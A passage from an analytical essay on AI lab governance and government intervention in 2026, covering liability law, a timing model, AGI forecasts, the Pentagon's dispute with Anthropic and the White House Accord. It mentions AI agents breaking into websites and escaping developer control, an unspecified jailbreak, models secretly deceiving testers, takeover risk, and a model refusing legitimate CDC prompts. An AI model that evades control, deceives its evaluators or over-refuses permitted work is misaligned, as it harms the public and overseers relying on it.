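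A donor is in a different position because she didn't create the danger. She can follow Barnett's advice and spend her money on problems that governments will neglect. So she can stop funding lab governance and still insist, without contradicting herself, that companies owe the public good safety rules.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

In late 2026, American officials mostly said the companies were responsible. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, a group President Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. When asked on 17 October about AI agents that break into government or private websites, Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk (2026). He also said the government should be "the cop on the beat", and his group was considering whether to make companies report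 incidents.

Bessent had already said that humans were responsible for what OpenAI's agents did and that there should be legal consequences. He accused an AI company of warning that it might destroy the world while asking the government to shield it from lawsuits. In October he added that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. But he also called their warnings about existential risk alarmist and wanted the industry to police itself.

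The officials were therefore holding companies responsible for harm while leaving them most of the decisions about how to prevent it. Clayton opposed a pause in AI development and said existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If that remains the policy, companies' own safety rules will matter a great deal, because the government will act mainly after an accident.

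The chief executives accept responsibility in more general terms. In September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, agreeing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results, but they did not promise to compensate anybody.

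OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the world must put up with some "bad things" from AI but not with catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). According to a Ukrainian account of the same interview, he would not restrict access to AI even in exchange for a guarantee against large-scale hacking and fraud (УНІАН, *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*). He may be right that the benefits are much larger, but the victims of a hack may not be the people who benefit. Liability is one way to make the company that profits compensate the victims.

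Existing law gives victims several ways to sue. At a congressional panel in October, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke said that someone claiming negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognized injury. Product liability might apply if a court considers an AI system a product and finds it defective. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes him as saying, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." The panellists thought liability would be harder to establish if a user had ordered the wrongdoing or if several people had modified an open model.

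California is testing some of this law. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that companies "bear the responsibility" for developing AI safely, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that he also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that no court has ruled yet. OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 cases, according to the complaint. If each of 80 cases counted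 as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company much more than the fine.

Some people want to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to laws in many places that hold a tiger's owner responsible for any injuries it causes. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

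The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which parts of lab governance are worth having. In a negligence case, a company can defend itself by showing that it followed a sensible procedure, so it gains from good paperwork even if the procedure achieves little. Under strict liability, it gains only from preventing the accident. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The test would save $4 million in expected damages, so a company that always had to pay would run it, even if nobody outside would ever know if it didn't.

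Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage companies from releasing open models. It is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims would bear at least nine tenths of the cost, so its owners would have too little financial reason to prevent the disaster. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents. Such insurance would make more money available and give insurers a reason to inspect companies' safety procedures before anything went wrong. But no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction, so the threat of paying can't be the only reason a company takes care.

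## How takeoff speed and timelines change the answer

A liability law or an emergency order does nothing about harm that happens before it takes effect. So the value of a company's own rules depends partly on how much of the danger comes before the government steps in. A small model illustrates how large this effect could be, though nobody has measured its inputs.

### How timing enters the calculation

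Let lab governance be worth 1 if the state never intervenes. Let *p* be the probability that the state intervenes, *F* the share of total risk that comes before it intervenes, and *r* the carry-over.

Company rules have their full effect on the risk that comes before the intervention. On the rest, which is 1 − *F* of the total, they keep only *r* of their effect and lose 1 − *r*. An intervention therefore costs (1 − *F*)(1 − *r*). It happens with probability *p*, so the expected value of lab governance is

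1 − *p*(1 − *F*)(1 − *r*).

If *F* is zero, this is the same as the earlier calculation for the displacement argument, which ignored timing.

| Case | *p* | *F* | *r* | Value | Value after crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state displaces company rules early | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| The state comes late, if at all | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| A law spreads a company's rule to its rivals | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.06 |

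Forgetting about governments would lead people to overvalue company rules almost threefold in the first case. In the second, it would hardly matter, because most of the danger has passed before governments act. In the third, it would lead people to undervalue company rules.

The last column allows for crowding out. If commitments reduce the chance of intervention by 0.1, and an intervention would do three times as much good as lab governance does alone, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. That cancels nearly all the value in the first case. The deduction is probably too large in the second case, because an intervention that misses 80% of the risk is unlikely to do as much good as an early one.

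Delay makes company rules more valuable if the state will discard them (the first case) and less valuable if it will turn them into law (the third). If *F* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, their value goes up from 0.35 to 0.68 in the first case and falls from 1.36 to 1.18 in the third.

*F* depends on how long the state takes to act compared with how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk is spread evenly over a ten-year takeoff and the state takes 22 months to act, *F* is 22/120, or about 0.18. If the takeoff lasts only a year, the same delay means *F* is 1, because the takeoff ends before the state acts.

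The risk probably won't be spread evenly, though. If each quarter of a two-year takeoff is twice as dangerous as the one before, the first year contains only 15/255, or 6%, of the risk, so a government that acted halfway through would do so before the other 94% arose. This helps the displacement argument, provided the government acts and its action works.

### Is there a fire alarm for AGI?

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that nobody will ever get a clear signal that AGI is close and that it is time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

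Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look panicky, so they glance at one another, see calm faces and stay put. A fire alarm is rather weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected the evidence for AGI to be more like smoke from under a door, which people can always explain away.

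He also doubted that experts would know when AGI was near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. When Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years, two of them hesitantly offered answers after a silence.

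These stories are all about experts who thought a breakthrough was further away than it was, but many technologies have arrived much later than promised. That doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's point, which is that an expert who doesn't yet know how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. He accepts that people also say "fifty years" when it is true. The wording of a question can change the answer too. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers, those asked when machines would do every *task* better than people gave a median of 44 years, and those asked about every *occupation* gave 121.

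Barnett, who expects gradual progress, treats the fire-alarm argument as part of Yudkowsky's older picture of a sudden takeoff. But the argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff, since people can argue for years about what warning signs mean. Governments also don't always need an alarm to act. The laws, summits and restrictions since 2023 all came without general agreement that AGI was near. The argument still gives reason to doubt that governments would take very expensive steps, such as halting all frontier training, on evidence that sensible people dispute.

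A METR assessment published in November 2026 is an example of such evidence. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The central estimate is close to the doubling that Anthropic's own policy uses as a trigger.

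Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, though much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. METR also warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress again.

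Some forecasters treated METR's assessment almost as an alarm and moved their predictions forward by a year or more. Others were irritated that anyone had needed it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi asked whether people really needed METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly about their own pace. Many people changed their minds only after an outside evaluator with access to internal data backed up the companies' claims. That partly resembles Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, where people wait for a sign from others, though METR's report also gave them new evidence.

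### How much AI advances while a law is on its way

The speed of legislation is easier to measure. The table shows the time from when each law was first proposed to when officials could enforce it against frontier model developers. The last column divides that time by four months, which is how long the length of tasks AI can complete has recently taken to double.

| Law | Proposed | Enforceable | Months | Doublings |
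|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 | about 16 |
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 | 5.5 |

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules later, and developers had to comply a year before the Commission could fine them. In December 2022 the researcher Haydn Belfield, who was optimistic about government action, expected the Act to pass in 2023, but it passed in 2024.

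SB 53 looks fast partly because California had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047. Measured from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the process took 23 months, about as long as New York's.

Three doublings multiply the length of task an AI can do by 8, and five and a half multiply it by about 45. On this trend, if an AI could do a one-hour task when New York's legislators first saw the RAISE Act, its successor would be able to do a 45-hour task by the time the law took effect. The European figure of sixteen doublings, a factor of more than 50,000, is much less meaningful because the four-month pace goes back only to about 2024, and progress was slower before that.

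The doubling refers to the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an AI is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software, so a 45-hour horizon would not mean that a model can replace somebody for a working week.

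The measured doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including on tasks where some or all of the people failed, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That would put New York's delay at between 5 and about 6 doublings. The horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

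Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Counting doublings probably overstates how much happened while the early laws were in progress.

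The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

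The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work inside the companies lags far behind the extrapolations, and that the gap is growing. Citing data from OpenAI and Google, he says OpenAI's time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

Figures on OpenAI's own research in its *Research acceleration* support part of this criticism. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

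But the same figures show fast growth. In March the agents managed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October they managed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the length of task they could handle at that modest level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with a four-month doubling time but doesn't establish it. Naam could still be right about the 80% level, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

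Even by a measure that shows slower progress, AI changes a lot while a legislature works on a law. A law that names particular capabilities or tests may be out of date by the time it takes effect, which is one argument for laws that require companies to keep their own policies current.

### Faster ways to act

Governments don't always need a new law to act. The US government got access to Fable 5 restricted without one. An official order can take just days, and even a week is only about a twentieth of a four-month doubling.

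Executive orders can also end quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 reporting order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had lasted fifteen months, less time than New York needed to bring its law into force.

A government also can't decide quickly about a danger it hasn't noticed. In the Medicare case, the Australian prime minister's office learnt of the breach 92 days after it happened, which is about three-quarters of a doubling time. Even if the prime minister had then signed an order within the hour, that would barely have shortened the total delay. An estimate of *F* has to add up the time it takes to notice a danger, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect, and a faster procedure shortens only the last two.

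Legislation and executive action are also less separate than they appear in the table. Most of the legislative delay happens only once. The European Commission can now order a company to restrict a model without a new legislative proposal, and New York's new office can write further rules. If a dangerous model appears in 2028, the delay in those places will be the time the regulator needs to act, provided existing law covers the problem. So anyone who treats 22 months as a permanent estimate of government reaction time will overestimate *F*.

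### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasts changed repeatedly in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

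Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed.

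After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every forecaster in the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

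They first worked out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and 80% of that (in multiplicative terms) comes from AI, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They then kept only the runs of their existing model that matched this figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler methods that extended recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

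The result depends heavily on METR's estimate, and the group's August forecasts are a reason for caution. Even the most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. The group concluded that the model was badly wrong, but METR's figure could also be too high. METR itself considered 1.3 possible. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

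Thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause.

How much legislators can do depends heavily on when AGI arrives. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher would already exist by then, and governments would have to rely on emergency powers and laws they had already passed. If AGI arrived in 2045, New York would have time to repeat the whole process behind the RAISE Act nine times.

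### Different strategies for different timelines

Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (December 2022), argued in *AGI Timelines in Governance* that people who expect AGI before 2030 should do different work from people who expect it later. He was 75% confident that corporate governance is more promising if AGI comes before 2030, and 65% confident that coordinating with national governments is more promising if it comes later.

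He reasoned that building the largest models takes years of accumulated expertise, so an early AGI would probably come from a company already trying to build one (he put this at 85%). There were fewer than fifteen such companies, and a small group of people could hope to influence them. If AGI came later, more than fifty companies might be trying to build it, and governments probably would be too. He expected the US government to act on extinction risk only with strong public support, which he thought would probably take more than seven years to build.

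Governments have moved faster than he expected in some ways. Within four years, three American states had passed frontier AI laws and the federal government had restricted a model. But he had predicted only that no *strong* national policies with good effects would exist, and his example of a strong policy was forcing companies to keep their best models cut off from the outside world during training. None of the three state laws requires this. His list of likely AGI builders also left out Anthropic, which shows how quickly effort aimed at particular companies can miss those that become important.

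Belfield replied that governments can direct a technology without building it. In the 1990s people expected private firms to dominate cyberwarfare. Contractors did much of the development, but the major states paid for it, regulated it and carried out the largest attacks. He thought AI might follow the same pattern before 2030. In response, simeon_c said that extra state money would mostly speed up AI, and that attempts to regulate something the public cares about usually end in weak compromises.

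Another reader objected that companies typically adopt expensive safety rules only when a powerful state requires them. If so, lab governance would be weakest when governments act too slowly to matter. The model can't show this because it fixes the value of lab governance at 1 when the state is absent.

One commenter pointed out that the percentages give the chance that a strategy is more promising on one timeline than another, but not how much more promising it is. Someone could be 75% sure that corporate governance is more promising on a pre-2030 timeline and still think the difference is trivial.

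A commenter called alexrjl objected that people should have a spread of probabilities over many years, not "a timeline". Moving the middle of that spread by two years changes the chance that AGI arrives before any given date by only a few percentage points. He worried that people who ignore this take reckless gambles that make sense only if AGI is certain to come soon.

The model's arithmetic supports him. In the first case, lab governance is worth 0.35. If *F* were 0.8 instead of 0.2 in a fast takeoff, lab governance would be worth 0.84 in that scenario. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% should therefore value lab governance at about 0.50. Raising that chance to 40% increases the value only to 0.55. Most news about AI progress should therefore change her plans very little, though an update as large as the AI Futures Project's in November would be an exception.

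Individuals can't cover as many possibilities as a large donor can. Campos replied that one person or small organisation should probably pick a date by which to solve its part of the problem, while big funders should prepare for many possibilities. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* makes a similar case for a portfolio of work across the whole community. Thezvi likewise thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and just as bad if an uneventful 2027 would make it fail.

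Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the best use of people's time and money depends on how soon each can have an effect. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. People who already know the field and can start immediately probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover by focusing on the earlier dates. Donors may do better by focusing on somewhat later dates, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Forethought calls this a rough note and treats its conclusions as tentative.

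The note also explains why early AGI would probably mean a fast takeoff. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest route and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would come mainly from better software. If each improvement in AI turns out to be hard to make, AGI will arrive later and the takeoff will also be slower. Early AGI would therefore give governments fewer years to prepare and less time to react once it arrives.

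### Why short timelines may not favour companies

Shorter timelines make company rules matter more only if governments take as long to act in an emergency as they do in normal times. In a one-year takeoff, a government that needs 22 months to act misses the whole takeoff, so lab governance keeps its full value of 1. If fear cuts the delay to two months, *F* falls to 0.17. With *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.1, lab governance is then worth about a third as much, slightly less than in the slow displacement case.

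Governments do sometimes speed up like this, as many did over Covid and Australia did after the Medicare breach. Rapid progress could also make intervention more likely. A model that replaces most of a company's staff would alarm voters and generals who had ignored years of warnings. The AI Futures Project published its forecast, which explicitly assumes no deliberate slowdown, partly in the hope of causing one.

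How much company rules matter depends heavily on whether the danger is visible. Break-ins, job losses and patient deaths get attention, but outsiders may see no sign until late that a model is secretly deceiving its testers or speeding up research inside one company. Company rules matter most if both AI advances quickly and the danger stays inside the company, because nobody else can then act in time. If AI advances quickly in public, a government might take control sooner than it would in a slow takeoff that never frightened anyone.

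Emergency action would also be crude. Officials with two weeks to decide could order every company to stop training, but they would probably need the companies' own test results to judge when training could safely resume. In that case *r* could be close to zero for a company's promise to pause and fairly high for its testing.

Company safeguards take time to build too. METR spent 78 days on its assessment of Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. A new evaluation team has to hire people, get access and learn how the company works, and a new board committee may take months before it can challenge an executive on a technical question. If the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027, most lab governance started in December 2026 will also come too late. Each company's existing rules could then matter a great deal, even though joining a company to write better ones would achieve very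 little.

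## How governments intervened in 2026

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 reporting order when he returned to office, but his administration intervened several times in 2026. Those interventions are a first test of the prediction that governments will take important decisions away from AI companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two red lines

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not at first treat these terms as a security problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting,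 and in July 2025 they signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them.

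In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order covered all suppliers, so it probably did more to displace companies' own rules than anything the Pentagon later did to Anthropic.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert the systems they supply. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

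In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, but he refused to give up the two red lines. Anthropic later insisted that operational decisions belonged to the military and that it had never wanted a role in them.

Shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies were cutting off access to Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

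The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but did not carry out the threat. It tried to direct Anthropic's operations, the fourth rung of the ladder, by threatening the company and then punishing it. Anthropic kept its rule but lost the Pentagon as a customer.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing the government's views, that it had not first given the company a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no authority to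 order contractors to shun Anthropic in unrelated business.

The government's entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it can't alter a model, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts after handing the model over. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

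Lin decided to issue a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lin also found that Anthropic hadn't done enough to prove one broader claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using the company's products.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation under this law by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority decided Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal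 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The appeals majority thought they had acted because of a contract dispute, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

The appeals ruling could affect more of lab governance than the original dispute did. Anthropic's two red lines were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. But companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the majority's reasoning applies to that training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. A company that wants defence work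 therefore has a reason to make the models it sells to the military refuse less often, though not necessarily those it sells to others.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A 2025 incident gives this some support. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal during a battle would be much worse. But the military has its own version of Claude and can test it beforehand, and if it still didn't trust the model, it could have stopped buying it. The appeals majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged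 Anthropic's reputation just as much.

The litigation continues. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would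 probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the other one, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government may still buy it.

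Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the appeals court noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. Anthropic has enough other customers that it can afford to keep a rule the Pentagon rejects, while a company that depended on defence contracts probably couldn't. The case therefore gives little reason to think that other suppliers would keep their red lines under similar pressure.

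### The June order and the restriction on Fable 5

The executive order of 2 June left far more to the companies. It was a slightly different version of an order the White House had pulled back in late May. Companies may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release, and officials test it against classified benchmarks under confidentiality protections. This is the second rung, testing without a veto. Companies keep their own release processes, and government experts may notice something they have missed, especially about cyberattacks. But the testing is for models headed for release, so it does little about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

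The government went further later the same month, when it temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 ready for release. According to The Cairo Review, the government directed the restriction after saying it believed it knew of a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards, but it gave no evidence or details. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

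This is the clearest case in 2026 of the federal government overriding a company's release decision. The source of officials' authority to do so is much less clear. The Cairo Review could not determine who had the power to delay or restrict a frontier model, and expects the dispute to lead to a more formal review process.

Public reports suggest that the warning came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud company. If so, the government acted quickly because another business alerted it. The Cairo Review expects cloud companies to become something like regulators, since they host the models and can see some of how they are used. That would give the government a source of information besides the developer, which weakens the argument that only the developer can know enough. But a cloud company mostly sees a model once it is running for customers. It is unlikely to know why the developer chose one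 safety test over another, or what staff found in training and decided to ignore.

### Is there a licensing system in practice?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that a Senate bill called the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It said this would "in effect" formalize the Trump administration's current approach. On paper, the bill would reverse that approach, because the June order expressly rejects a duty to get permission.

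They did not explain the remark, but the events of June suggest what they may have meant. The Cairo Review cited reports that several AI executives believed officials now expected early access to advanced models and constant consultation about major releases. The companies have reasons to cooperate with a request they could legally refuse, because they want the same government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and contracts, and they have seen officials get a finished model restricted.

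In practice, officials therefore seem to rely on informal review backed by a threat of intervention, which falls well short of licensing. A company can currently release its model if officials do nothing, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait for their approval. The Fable 5 restriction also came with no details, while a licensing agency would normally publish its standards and give reasons for a refusal, which the company could challenge in court.

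The evidence for even this is thin, since the account of what executives believed is second-hand and dates from June. If it is right, company processes still determine when a model is ready, which tests it has passed and what officials hear about it. But executives now also have to guess what the White House will tolerate. That may make them more careful about hacking, which worries officials, but not about deception, which officials have said much less about.

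### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. The controls, audits and board reviews it calls for are all parts of lab governance, and some signatories already had versions of them. Much like the state laws, the accord asks other companies to adopt the most careful companies' practices, but it has no penalties. It barely reaches the first rung, because it gives officials no right to inspect anything.

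Five days later, Trump set up Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic "hostile" in his memo. Trump asked the group to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, but gave it no new power over companies.

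The group met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, which CNA (2026) listed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for introducing controls that watch for models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
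- By the same date, each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

Hashim and colleagues described the December date as a deadline set by the task force. The White House statement says the companies agreed to the date. It says only that they will try to hold the board meetings, and it mentions no penalty for missing any of the dates.

The schedule is also tight. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December will have one month before its board committee is due to meet. METR needed 78 days to assess Anthropic, even though it already knew the company's models. In January most boards will probably be reviewing audit plans rather than results. The announcements will show whether companies did the paperwork on time, but it will take longer to find out whether an auditor can make a company change a decision.

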